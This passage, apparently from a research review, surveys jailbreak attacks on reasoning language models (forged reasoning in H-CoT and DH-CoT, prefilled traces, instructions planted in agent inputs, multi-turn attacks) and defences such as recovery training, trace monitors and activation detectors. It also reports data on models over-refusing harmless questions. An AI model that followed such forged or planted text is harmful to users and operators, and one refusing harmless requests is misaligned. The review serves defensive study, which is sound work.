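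Only the DeepSeek models share both a base model and a size. The direct Qwen model specialises in programming, which might make it more willing to write malware, but the DeepSeek pair shows a similar drop (from 89.5% to 64.2%). In the third pair, Meta trained the direct model, and NVIDIA, where one of the researchers works, trained the smaller reasoning model. So we can't tell whether Nemotron resisted TAP because of its reasoning or because of NVIDIA's other training.

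### Before and after reasoning training

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy et al., 2026) compares reasoning models with instruct models, which are ordinary chat models trained to follow instructions. The 15 models had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Each reasoning model had learned from worked solutions, through reinforcement learning, or by distillation from a stronger model.

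Kini and colleagues found that the safety score on HADES, a set of harmful prompts, fell from 80% for the instruct models to 20% for distilled reasoning models, so the attack success rate rose from 20% to 80%. They report this result only for distillation and don't break it down by model.

The pairs are also less closely matched than they look, because DeepSeek built its distilled models from base models, two of them specialised in mathematics, rather than from the instruct models in this comparison. The distilled models may never have had the instruct models' safety training. The 60-point gap is a good reason not to assume that a distilled model is safe, but it doesn't show that learning to reason destroyed existing safety training.

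The study gives more detail on toxicity, which it measured by having models continue offensive text and scoring the result from 0 to 100. In one condition, the system prompt told the model to be offensive or to ignore content policies, much as a jailbreak would:

| Instruct model | Its toxicity | Toxicity of its reasoning counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 50.1 (distilled) |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.3 | 29.0 and 69.6 (reinforcement learning) |
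| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.5 | 43.3 (worked solutions), 36.4 (distilled), 36.2 and 36.0 (reinforcement learning) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 47.2 (worked solutions), 46.4 (distilled) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.7 | 57.0 (worked solutions), 47.7 (distilled) |

Toxicity rose in every comparison that started below 30 and fell in every one that started above 50. With only five starting points, this could be chance, but it fits the idea that reasoning training overwrites much of a model's earlier behaviour, good or bad. These scores are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because they measure offensive text rather than help with harmful requests.

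With an ordinary system prompt, the training method mattered more. Training on worked solutions raised average toxicity from 24.0 to 41.9, while distillation left it at about 20. (The published baseline of 17.7 averages all five instruct models, including two with no counterpart trained on worked solutions.) "Less safe" is too simple a description of the change, because the models trained on worked solutions also refused 83% of short, harmless questions about right and wrong, compared with 0.5% for their instruct counterparts.

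Kini and colleagues propose that these problems come from drift, meaning how far the new model's outputs have moved from the old model's. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability. For a model that reasons, it splits in two:

D(trace and answer) = D(trace) + average D(answer, given the trace)

A model can therefore drift a long way just because its reasoning traces change, even if it would still give the old answer after any particular trace. On harmless ethics questions, drift was 19 for a small model trained with reinforcement learning, 27 for a distilled one and 410 for one trained on worked solutions, which also had the worst failures. But small differences per token add up over a long output, so the measure partly reflects length. The researchers describe drift as a warning sign and don't claim that it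 causes the failures.

### DeepSeek with and without its filter

DeepSeek found one of the largest gaps between a reasoning model and its direct-answering counterpart in its own tests. The company wrote 1,120 test questions on sensitive subjects, in Chinese and English, and combined them at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o classified each response as safe, unsafe or a bare rejection.

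DeepSeek tested its models with and without the filter that its official service uses. The filter looks for risky keywords in the user's message. If it finds any, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3, which checks it against written safety standards. The results for other companies' models include whatever filters those companies use.

| Model | Unsafe, plain question | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Rejected, with jailbreak |
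|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

Without the official service's filter, jailbreaks made R1 give unsafe responses more than twice as often as V3, which has the same base model. The filter almost eliminated this difference. The official service would therefore have been fairly well protected against the jailbreaks, while the downloaded weights gave unsafe responses nearly every time. The filter worked mostly by rejecting R1's conversations outright. The test used only sensitive questions, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary conversations the filter would block.

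The reverse was true of OpenAI's models. The reasoning model o1 gave fewer unsafe responses than GPT-4o, and under attack it had the lowest rate of unsafe responses of any model tested without DeepSeek's filter. OpenAI's own filters may partly explain this, as DeepSeek suspects. Still, anyone who claims that reasoning models are generally easier to jailbreak has to explain why R1 and o1 had results at opposite extremes in the same test.

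The comparison also depends on whether the judge evaluates the reasoning trace as well as the answer. On plain HarmBench requests without the filter, V3 was safe 67% of the time. R1 was safe 58% of the time when only its answer counted, and 35% when its trace counted too. DeepSeek attributes R1's low scores largely to copyright-related requests, such as those for song lyrics, so much of the gap has little to do with dangerous instructions.

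### Forged reasoning on models that don't reason

H-CoT forges text resembling a model's work in progress, so it ought to depend on the target having reasoning to imitate. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI models with and without reasoning in *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts*. They also built a stronger version, DH-CoT, which adds a message in the developer role, ranked above the user in OpenAI's chain of command. The attacker needs API access to send this message. A third attack, D-Attack, uses a developer message without forged reasoning.

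The table shows success rates on the 50 Malicious-Educator requests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly, and the other four models reason first.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o1 | o3-mini | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-CoT | 92% | 96% | 70% | 80% | 16% | 40% |
| DH-CoT | 96% | 100% | 90% | 96% | 32% | 56% |
| D-Attack | 96% | 62% | – | – | 0% | 0% |

Forged reasoning worked better on the models with no reasoning stage than on most models with one. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 refused all the plain requests, so the attack made them comply. These models write no separate trace that they could confuse with the forgery, so they more likely treated it as a plan or an example to follow. This supports the suspicion that H-CoT works partly because of the content of the forged text. The result is less informative about CoT Forgery, which largely failed when its text lacked the style of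 a real trace.

GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini are useful to compare because the versions tested are dated two days apart in April 2025. The two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were far more resistant to all three attacks. That may be because OpenAI gave them better safety training, and the table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to reasoning. H-CoT succeeded 96% of the time against the older o1-mini, also a reasoning model. DeepInception, an older attack based on nested fiction, succeeded against o1-mini 54% of the time, compared with 8% to 30% for the direct models.

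### Switching reasoning on and off

Tests that switch reasoning on and off in one model avoid most of these problems. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) tested established jailbreaks in both modes and found that they succeeded more often with reasoning on for almost every model. Models sometimes gave harmful answers even after identifying the question as harmful.

Two later studies of small or inexpensive models also suggest that reasoning makes models easier to jailbreak. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), turning reasoning on lowered the share of safe responses from 75.6% to 52.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 99.8% to 75.0% for Pangu-Embedded-7B. The paper suggests that each step of reasoning gives the model another chance to justify complying.

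*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) planted instructions in material read by an agent running Qwen-Flash. With reasoning on, a plainly worded injection succeeded 66% of the time in a banking task, up from 33%, and 44% in a travel task, up from 27%. The rate rose in seven of the eight published comparisons. However, this kind of attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the planted task:

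p(success) = p(accepts the instruction) × p(completes the task)

Reasoning could make a model better at completing injected tasks without making it more likely to be fooled into attempting them. The paper says that reasoning does improve completion, but it doesn't measure the two effects separately. The result is equally bad for the victim either way.

Ri and colleagues also counted refusals of harmless requests. When they reasoned, none of the four models tested got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Reasoning mostly changed how willing the models were to help, without making them much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Whether reasoning makes a model safer can also depend on the attack. With the stacked ciphers, reasoning helped Claude resist attacks that used one cipher but made it more vulnerable to those that used two or more.

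Switching reasoning off doesn't necessarily restore safety. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) found that reasoning models that also read images still produced unsafe outputs when their reasoning was cut short or suppressed. Much of their weakness probably lies in the second bracket of the earlier formula.

Separate reasoning and direct versions of a model allow only a looser comparison, but some results strongly favour reasoning. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) used an attack that builds up over several messages. The attack succeeded on 97 of 100 harmful requests to Kimi K2, taking 1.6 messages on average, but on only 42 of 100 to Kimi K2 Thinking, taking 17.2. This resistance depends on the attack, since the best single strategy in FAR.AI's prefill tests succeeded against Kimi K2 Thinking over 90% of the time.

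It is becoming impossible for outsiders to test some leading models both with and without reasoning. Claude Fable 5's interface rejects attempts to disable reasoning, and researchers in the agent-hijacking study could only minimise it in Gemini 3 Flash. Outsiders can only compare different levels of reasoning effort in such models.

### More kinds of attack, or less safety overall?

There is good evidence that reasoning creates new ways to attack a model. People often merge this with the separate claim that reasoning makes the model less safe overall. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) tried to make agents leak records from a protected database, using the same injected text with and without tags that mark it as reasoning. The tags more than tripled the success rate on GLM-5.3-Flash, to 13.4% of 1,000 runs, though their effect varied by model. Prefilled traces and overthinking attacks also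 exploit the reasoning output, which models that answer directly don't produce.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first. An attacker who can choose freely will use whatever works best, so a model's weakness is closer to a maximum than to a count:

weakness = max(A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ)

A new attack can't lower the highest success rate among all attacks, but reasoning and the accompanying safety training may lower the success rates of the other attacks. In the DH-CoT study, the best attack succeeded on 100% of requests to GPT-4.1 and 38% to o3, using a second version of the developer message. So o3 was safer against the attacks tested, even though it has a reasoning stage that attackers can target. For DeepSeek-R1 without its filter, both claims appear to be true.

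The 2025 results are also a poor guide to current models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* tested TAP and a single-message persuasion attack on three Claude models. Across both attacks, 2.7% of attempts succeeded on Fable 5, 5.8% on Opus 4.8 and 8.2% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. These rates are far below the 81.5% that TAP reached on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, although the studies used different requests and judges. The persuasion attack alone succeeded in 7.6% of attempts on Fable 5.1 but only 0.4% on Fable 5, so even closely related models from one developer can differ widely.

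## Can training make a model's safety reasoning hard to hijack?

A harmful answer usually requires reasoning that goes wrong and a model that doesn't recover from it. As a rough model:

p(harmful answer) = p(reasoning goes wrong) × [1 − p(model recovers)]

Suppose a jailbreak sends the model's reasoning wrong on 40% of requests, and the model recovers in a quarter of those cases. The attack then succeeds on 0.4 × 0.75, or 30%, of requests. Training that cuts the 40% to 5% lowers the success rate to about 4%. But an attacker who can write the reasoning trace can make it wrong every time, so the attack succeeds on 75% of requests regardless of that training. This may be why TARS and SafeChain, which were trained to reason about safety, failed when an attacker supplied reasoning that looked finished. A defence against such attackers has to make the model recover more often.

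### Judging each step before the answer

In *Reasoning-to-Defend*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained chat models to reason in steps and to label each step as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. They collected reasoning traces from a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion parameters, using ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and harmful ones from AdvBench. A guard model then checked the steps and supplied more accurate labels.

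The training has two objectives. One is plain imitation, which makes every token of the collected traces more likely. The other compares the right label for a step with the opposite one:

loss = −log σ(log P(right label) − log P(opposite label))

Here σ is the logistic function, and the expression simplifies to −log[P(right) ÷ (P(right) + P(opposite))]. If the model gives the right label a probability of 0.6 and the opposite label 0.2, the loss is −log 0.75, or 0.29. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, the loss falls to 0.05.

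The researchers trained six models and attacked them with JailbreakBench's 100 requests. After training, PAIR's success rate fell from 38–66% to 0–11%. GCG, which uses a model's weights to find a string that triggers compliance, succeeded at most 5% of the time after training. But a simple filter for unnatural text also limited GCG to at most 4%, so the PAIR result is better evidence for the method.

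These attacks were also transferred from other models rather than developed against the trained ones. None of them forged or prefilled reasoning. An attacker who can write the reasoning trace could also write "safe" labels into it, and the experiments don't show whether the model would rely on them. Zhu and colleagues report that the training avoids excessive refusals and preserves general ability.

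### Drafting an answer and checking it

A disguised request may look harmless until someone tries to answer it. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore teach a model to summarise its intended answer in one to five sentences, check the summary against a safety policy, and then reply or refuse. They call this method Answer-Then-Check.

The training data required draft answers to harmful requests. Most models refuse to write these, so the researchers used an uncensored one. An ordinary chat model answered the harmless requests and summarized all the answers, and a third model explained which policy each summary broke or why it broke none. Removing contradictory examples left 80,426, of which 45,251 were for harmless requests. Many of the harmless requests imitate the style of a jailbreak, so the model being trained can't succeed by refusing everything that looks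 strange.

They fine-tuned two small chat models on these examples. A second version used reinforcement learning with rewards for safe summaries, safe final answers, the correct format and helpful replies to harmless requests. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The attacks used StrongREJECT requests, and Llama Guard judged the attacks.

| Version | PAIR success | TAP success | Harmless requests answered | Average score on maths, coding and knowledge |
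|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74% | 58% | 93.3% | 61.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 30% | 15% | 95.0% | 59.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3% | 0.3% | 96.8% | 57.6% |

Llama Guard also supplied the safety reward, so the last row could partly reflect training to score well with Llama Guard. HarmBench's classifier, which wasn't used in the reward, also showed PAIR almost never succeeding against that version. For the fine-tuned model, it put PAIR's success rate at 10%, compared with 30% under Llama Guard.

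Cao and colleagues also trained a model with their own version of OpenAI's deliberative alignment, in which the model reasons about the policy without drafting an answer. It resisted 85% of PAIR prompts written for another model, compared with 90% for the fine-tuned Answer-Then-Check model, a difference of 16 out of 313 requests. Drafting an answer may help, but the result depends on how well the researchers reproduced OpenAI's method.

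The gain from reinforcement learning is also harder to attribute to checking than it looks. Rewarding a safe summary teaches the model to avoid harm in the draft, so fewer drafts need correcting. Safer drafts are useful on an open-weight model, where anyone can read a harmful draft even if the final answer is a refusal.

Fine-tuning lowered ability scores by two to four percentage points on Llama and two to three on Qwen2.5-7B. The extra steps also slowed the fine-tuned Qwen model from 58 to 77 seconds on a set of mathematics problems. Adding 1,000 ordinary examples to the training data taught it to skip the check for such questions, which removed most of the delay.

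PAIR and TAP revise their prompts based on the target's replies, so they are tougher tests than fixed prompts. The fine-tuned models also resisted a prefill attack better than the originals. But none of the attacks put forged reasoning in the user's message. An attack designed for this defence might supply a completed safety check that approves the request, much as Struppek and colleagues did with gpt-oss's safety assessment.

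### Starting from someone else's bad reasoning

Peng and colleagues showed that a weak model's flawed reasoning can make a safer model comply. They also developed RECAP, a training method to prevent this. It starts some of the model's reasoning traces with flawed thinking and rewards the model for recovering.

The training set has 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. For the harmful requests, the researchers took unsafe reasoning from a distilled DeepSeek model. For the harmless ones, they first trained that model to be overcautious, then took its reasoning towards refusal. In their preferred setting, they put up to 500 words of this reasoning at the start of the trace for half the safety prompts and added none to the mathematics problems.

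The model continues each trace several times, and a reward R scores each final answer. The training compares every answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (R − average R) ÷ standard deviation of R

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Training makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. It adjusts the probabilities of only the tokens the model wrote, so the model doesn't learn to produce the inserted reasoning. If all the answers earn the same reward, their advantages are all zero. A model that already refuses nearly every plain harmful request therefore learns little from more of them, while inserting bad reasoning at the start gives it failures to learn from.

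The next table compares RECAP with the same reinforcement learning but no bad starts, both applied to a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The first four rows give the share of unsafe answers. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Test | Original | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, plain | 42% | 3% | 0.3% |
| StrongREJECT, trace begins badly | 55% | 21% | 1.3% |
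| StrongREJECT, whole trace replaced | – | 30% | 1.9% |
| WildJailbreak | 76% | 27% | 11% |
| Helpful answers on XSTest | 90% | 78% | 92% |
| MATH-500 accuracy | 81% | 82% | 84% |

Ordinary training looks almost as good as RECAP on plain requests, but RECAP does better when the reasoning starts badly, and it does so without making the model refuse more harmless questions. Training on reasoning that starts overcautiously probably helps prevent those extra refusals, because it stops the model from learning that refusing is always right.

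The bad reasoning is essential. Inserting safe reasoning instead made the model less safe than inserting none, presumably because the model could earn the reward by continuing the reasoning it was given. Inserting bad reasoning for every safety prompt also worked less well than inserting it for half of them, since the model got no practice at starting safely by itself.

Peng and colleagues then attacked their own defence. After the model had recovered, they told it to disregard its reasoning and inserted the bad start again. Three rounds raised the share of unsafe answers from 1.3% to 2.6%, compared with a rise from 21% to 30% for ordinary training. This adaptive attack was mild because the inserted text came from a small model and was not optimised against RECAP. GCG is a stronger test because it searches for a string that makes the trace open with agreement, and it succeeded 12% of the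 time. Requests disguised as code succeeded 15% to 21% of the time.

### Starting from the model's own mistakes

Reasoning that a model did not write may not resemble its own mistakes. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses unsafe reasoning that the model generates itself. During training, a guard model labels each token of the reasoning trace. If it finds two unsafe tokens in a row, the software cuts the trace at the first unsafe token and stores the beginning. The model later has to continue from that point, and earns a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 otherwise. For harmless requests, a refusal also earns 0. The software discards the oldest entries as the store fills, so the examples continue to reflect the model's current mistakes.

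The researchers trained three small reasoning models on 3,000 requests and compared Self-ReSET with their own runs of RECAP. On WildJailbreak, 5% of Qwen3-8B's answers were unsafe after Self-ReSET, compared with 20% after RECAP and 17% after ordinary reinforcement learning. RECAP therefore gave this model no benefit over ordinary reinforcement learning, although it did help a distilled Llama model. These results suggest that RECAP's advantage depends on the setup. They don't refute Peng and colleagues' original results, because the new runs used different training data and no mathematics.

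Self-ReSET cost little. Qwen3-8B answered 96.4% of XSTest questions, down from 98.8%, and its score on contest mathematics rose from 60.0% to 62.3%.

Both methods did badly against H-CoT, which puts forged reasoning in the user's message. The researchers used the versions that Kuo and colleagues had made from DeepSeek-R1's traces:

| Training | Unsafe answers, distilled Qwen-7B | Unsafe answers, distilled Llama-8B |
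|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| SafeChain | 99% | 99.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 97% | 99% |
| RECAP | 98% | 89.5% |
| Self-ReSET | 76.5% | 63% |

The training did not include H-CoT, which is hard to spot because its forged text reads like ordinary work on a legitimate task. Recovery training teaches a model to turn back from reasoning that looks unsafe, so the model may not turn back when no point in the reasoning is obviously unsafe.

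The forged text may not have caused all of these failures, since DeepSeek-R1 complied with most of the same requests without it. Zhang and colleagues don't report how their trained models respond to the requests without the forged text, so we can't tell how many failures it caused. Either way, a model that gives unsafe answers to 63% of the requests is not well protected.

### Does Claude Haiku 4.5 notice that the text isn't its own?

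A model could also resist hijacking through what Wang and colleagues call prefill awareness, the ability to distinguish its own earlier output from text that someone else has inserted or edited. This would directly remedy role confusion. Brůna and colleagues suggest it may explain Claude Haiku 4.5's near-immunity to prefills, but they did not test whether the model noticed them.

Wang and colleagues' results make this explanation less likely. They studied Haiku on trivial preferences, using inserted text in its own style and the same text rephrased by other models. For text that argued against Haiku's preference, their regression implies that a foreign style multiplied the odds of detection by about 16 (22.7 × 0.70), but the odds of resistance by only about 1.07 (0.71 × 1.50). Making the text much easier to recognise as foreign thus had almost no effect on whether Haiku followed it.

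Models may also detect clumsily inserted text without a deep sense of which text is their own. When Claude Opus 4.5 identified tampered reasoning, 97% of its explanations cited an odd structure, chiefly a visible reasoning tag that it rarely writes in casual answers. The September prefill study also put the forged reasoning inside visible tags, so Haiku had the same clue. But Haiku resisted just as well when the prefill was a short statement of agreement with no tags, so this clue can't explain the result either.

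However, Opus 4.5's resistance rose by 17 to 45 percentage points when a system prompt warned it about possible prefills, depending on where the prefilled text appeared. But the warning also told Opus not to let foreign text steer it, so the model may simply have followed that instruction. In one setting, Opus abandoned 12% of its genuine answers with the warning, up from 1% without it.

The simplest explanation is that Haiku rejects harmful content regardless of who appears to have written it. Researchers could test this by giving Haiku harmful prefills in its own style and in an unfamiliar one, then measuring how often it detects and resists each kind. They would also need harmless prefills in both styles as a control, to check whether an unfamiliar style alone makes Haiku change course. If Haiku detected one style more often but resisted both equally, its resistance would not be due to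 recognizing the prefills.

A stronger test would keep the text the same and change the model's internal record of having written it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) studies prefill detection in Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, and its methods include patching the values that a model stores as it reads and writes. Only Anthropic could do this with Haiku. Anthropic could also compare versions of Haiku from before and after each stage of safety training, which would show which stages produced the resistance.

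### Reminders inserted during the reasoning

A developer can also intervene while the model is reasoning, without retraining it. The software pauses the trace, adds a sentence about safety, and lets the model continue. This defensive prefill works for the same reason as a prefill attack. The 2025 survey *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* describes an early version called Thinking Intervention.

Later methods differ mainly in when they add the reminder. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) looks for a shift in attention that marks the point where the model stops restating the question and starts working on it. The SafeRemind method, from *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026), uses entropy, here the model's uncertainty about its next token:

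H = −Σ p(token) × log₂ p(token)

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, while a 99% to 1% split gives 0.08 bits. The method inserts its reminder when the entropy follows certain patterns. It improved safety without reducing reasoning ability in tests on five reasoning models and six benchmarks.

Telling a model to reconsider, without saying why, is probably not enough. When Yang and colleagues ended an inserted passage with a prompt to reconsider, accuracy rose considerably if the passage contained a wrong solution, but only slightly if the passage was irrelevant to the question. Even the larger gains left the models far below their normal accuracy. A reminder that names the danger may work better, since the model doesn't have to discover what is wrong.

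*J-Anchor* records the strength of the harm and refusal signals in the activations before the prefill, then restores whatever refusal signal the prefill removes, without adding any text. In its experiments, a prefill weakens the refusal signal much faster than the harm signal, which matches Kwon's finding that models still represent a request as harmful while answering it. The method reduced attack success on four models with little change to their ordinary behaviour.

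These interventions all depend on the software around the model. A company serving the model can apply them to every request, but someone who downloads the weights can leave them out. Recovery learned in training comes with the weights, although further training could remove it.

### How much of each attack remains

The table gives the share of unsafe answers after training. The models have 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the studies used different requests and judges, so small differences between rows mean little. "Untested" means the study's published experiments don't include that kind of attack. The H-CoT figures all come from Zhang and colleagues' comparison, and SafeChain's prefill figure from Peng and colleagues'.

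| Method | Disguised or rewritten requests | Prefilled reasoning | Forged reasoning in the prompt (H-CoT) | Attack redesigned for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | 36% to 53% (WildJailbreak, Llama-8B) | 40% | 99% to 99.5% | Untested here |
| Reasoning-to-Defend | 0% to 11% (PAIR, transferred) | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Answer-Then-Check, fine-tuned | 30% (PAIR), 15% (TAP) | Lower than the original model | Untested | Untested |
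| Answer-Then-Check, reinforcement learning | 3% (PAIR), 0.3% (TAP) | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| RECAP | 8% to 11% (WildJailbreak) | 1% to 2% | 89.5% to 98% | 2.6% (three resets) |
| Self-ReSET | 5% to 9% (WildJailbreak) | Recovery stayed stable as the bad start grew longer | 63% to 76.5% | Untested |

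## Which safeguards around the model have held?

Several safeguards around a model have stopped known attacks, but few have been tested against attacks redesigned to get past them. These safeguards are separate from the model's own training. They limit what a user can send, check the request, monitor the model while it reasons, check the answer, and restrict abusive accounts.

Developers usually combine several safeguards. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. If all three miss the same attacks, 10% get through. Real filters probably fall somewhere in between.

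### What the interface lets a user write

A prefill attack works only through an interface that lets the user write part of the model's output. In 2026, Brůna and colleagues checked which interfaces allowed this. Their table lists endpoints, the addresses where a developer's software sends requests.

| Endpoint | Continues a prefilled answer | Has an editable reasoning field | Safety filter on by default |
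|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (both main endpoints) | No, ignores the text | No | – |
| Gemini 3, Google's own format | No | No | No |
| Gemini 3, OpenAI-compatible format | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4 (beta) | Yes | Yes | Undocumented |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | No | Yes, permanently |

Google removed prefill from Gemini 3's own endpoint but left it available on a second one, which accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Brůna and colleagues sent their attacks on Gemini through this second endpoint, including the combination that succeeded 99% of the time. Some Claude models newer than Haiku 4.5 reject prefills altogether.

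A model without a reasoning field is very little safer, because an attacker who can prefill the answer can put made-up reasoning there. Without prefill, an attacker could still use a system prompt to require a certain reply format, and some interfaces let developers make chosen tokens more likely. The researchers list these alternatives but did not test them.

Interface restrictions don't stop attacks that arrive as ordinary input, such as forged reasoning in a user message, long puzzles, disguised requests or text planted in a web page. Removing special tokens from that input blocks one kind of imitation, but redesigned attacks on gpt-oss worked without the tokens.

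### Filters on the request

An input filter is most likely to stop attacks that leave the harmful request in plain words, as most prefill attacks do. Brůna and colleagues recommend that the filter also check any prefill or reasoning the user supplies. Google leaves Gemini 3's filter off unless a developer turns it on, which may have contributed to the high success rates of attacks on Gemini.

A filter that looks for harmful words can miss ciphers and mathematical rewrites, which hide those words, and overthinking attacks, which may contain none. A filter that reacts strongly to sensitive words also blocks harmless questions, such as one from a shopkeeper about common shoplifting methods. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in SelfDefend, which has a language model check each prompt.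 SelfDefend caught 99% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 4% of ordinary prompts, but it flagged 55% of harmless prompts that contained sensitive words. Adding such prompts to its training data lowered the 55% figure to 26%.

Filtering adds more overhead when the model acts as an agent because, as Mia and colleagues point out, the extra model calls can recur at every stage of planning, tool use and checking. A half-second filter that runs once per step would add 20 seconds to a 40-step task.

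The filter on DeepSeek's official service made R1 far safer against jailbreaks, but the test used a fixed set of templates, and nobody revised the prompts to get around the filter.

### Monitoring the trace

A company that runs a model can check the reasoning trace while the model writes it, even if users never see it. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a monitor that does this. The monitor splits the trace at blank lines and sends each new step to a second language model, along with the question and all the earlier steps. The second model looks for nine kinds of error, including misreading the question, calculating wrongly, going in loops and drifting from the goal. If it finds one, the monitor stops the first model.

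The researchers tested the monitor on 193 correct traces and 450 faulty ones, in which it had to find the first bad step. They compared the monitor with a hallucination checker, which looks for factual errors, and a process reward model, which scores each step of a mathematical solution.

| Checker | Found the first bad step | Correct traces wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination checker | 36.2% | 84.5% |
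| Process reward model | 68.0% | 3.6% |
| Monitor without the list of errors | 63.1% | 1.0% |
| Full monitor | 87.1% | 1.0% |

Both monitors in the table use Gemini 3 Flash. The list of errors mattered most for loops, where it raised the monitor's accuracy from 2% to 94%.

The 1.0% false alarm rate comes from two of 193 traces, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.7%. It might also be higher on long traces. If a ten-step solution triggers a false alarm 1% of the time, and every step carries the same independent risk, a 200-step trace would trigger one 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰).

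Wang and colleagues then ran the monitor during live attacks. BadChain, which puts corrupted worked examples in the prompt, made DeepSeek-V3.2 give wrong answers to 78% of questions without the monitor and none with it. Planting a wrong answer in the prompt worked 30% of the time without the monitor and 3% with it. OverThink made a distilled DeepSeek model write 3.4 times its normal amount of reasoning without the monitor and 0.67 times with it.

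A figure below 1 means the monitor often stopped the model before it had done its usual reasoning. This saves the operator money, but the user may get no answer, so an attacker trying to disrupt the service could still succeed. The live tests also used GPT-4o as the monitor, which found the first bad step only 68.7% of the time in the earlier test. The false alarm rate for the full monitor applies to Gemini 3 Flash. A monitor that stops too many traces would also prevent wrong answers.

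The monitor adds little delay because it works in parallel. It increased response time by 4% during BadChain on DeepSeek-V3.2, and it shortened the response to one looping attack from 428 seconds to less than 4. In another case, the looping text had no blank lines, so the software treated it as a single long step, and the response took 50 seconds instead of 42. An attacker could try to cause this deliberately.

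Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the monitor's resilience to adaptive evasion needs further study, although their abstract describes the monitor as resilient. The live tests used existing attacks.

The monitor also doesn't screen for harmful content. A sound plan for a crime contains no logical error, so the execution text in H-CoT could pass every check. Chain-of-Thought Hijacking could also pass, because solving the puzzle is part of the user's request. Catching these attacks would require a guard model that screens the trace for harm, but the 18 guard models in the TRACE study were less accurate on traces than on requests or answers.

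### Detectors that read activations

An activation detector uses the model's internal numbers instead of its text. Zhang and colleagues base their method, MTK, on the assumption that a harmless prompt stays close to other harmless prompts in every layer of the network, while a jailbreak looks harmful in some layers and harmless in others.

MTK first stores the activations of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. For a new prompt, it sorts all 1,600 by distance at each layer and records how far down the list the nearest harmless one appears:

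trajectory = [r₁, r₂, …, r_L]

Here r₁ is the position in the first layer and r_L is the position in the last. In a hypothetical four-layer model, a harmless prompt might give [1, 1, 2, 1] and a jailbreak [40, 300, 120, 3]. In practice, MTK averages the positions of the ten nearest harmless prompts. A separate program, trained only on harmless trajectories, flags unusual ones.

MTK's training includes no jailbreaks, so every attack in the tests was new to it. Across ten attacks on Llama 2 7B, MTK gave a jailbreak a higher anomaly score than a harmless prompt about 94% of the time. With the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, it caught 95% of jailbreaks made with GCG. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that contained sensitive words.

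Those tests contained equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, which is far from normal use. Suppose 1 in 1,000 prompts is a jailbreak. Among 100,000 prompts, MTK would catch 95 of the 100 jailbreaks and flag 4,995 harmless prompts, so about 1 alarm in 54 would be real. A developer could use such a detector to decide which prompts need a closer check, but blocking everything it flags would annoy many users.

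MTK reads the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. That could help against prefills, since Kwon found that small models still represent a request as harmful when a prefill makes them answer it. MTK can't detect reasoning that goes wrong later, and it might detect little at the start if the request is written in a good cipher.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) uses a model's activations to estimate how strongly each layer shows signs of a jailbreak, then skips the layers that score above 0.7. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been altered to remove its refusals, this stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts.

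The 78% figure includes garbled replies to jailbreaks as successful defences, and the published results don't show how many of the 100 prompts worked before the intervention. The figure also covers only familiar attacks, because the test prompts came from the same collection as the training jailbreaks and none came from an automated search.

### What happens when the attacker knows the defence?

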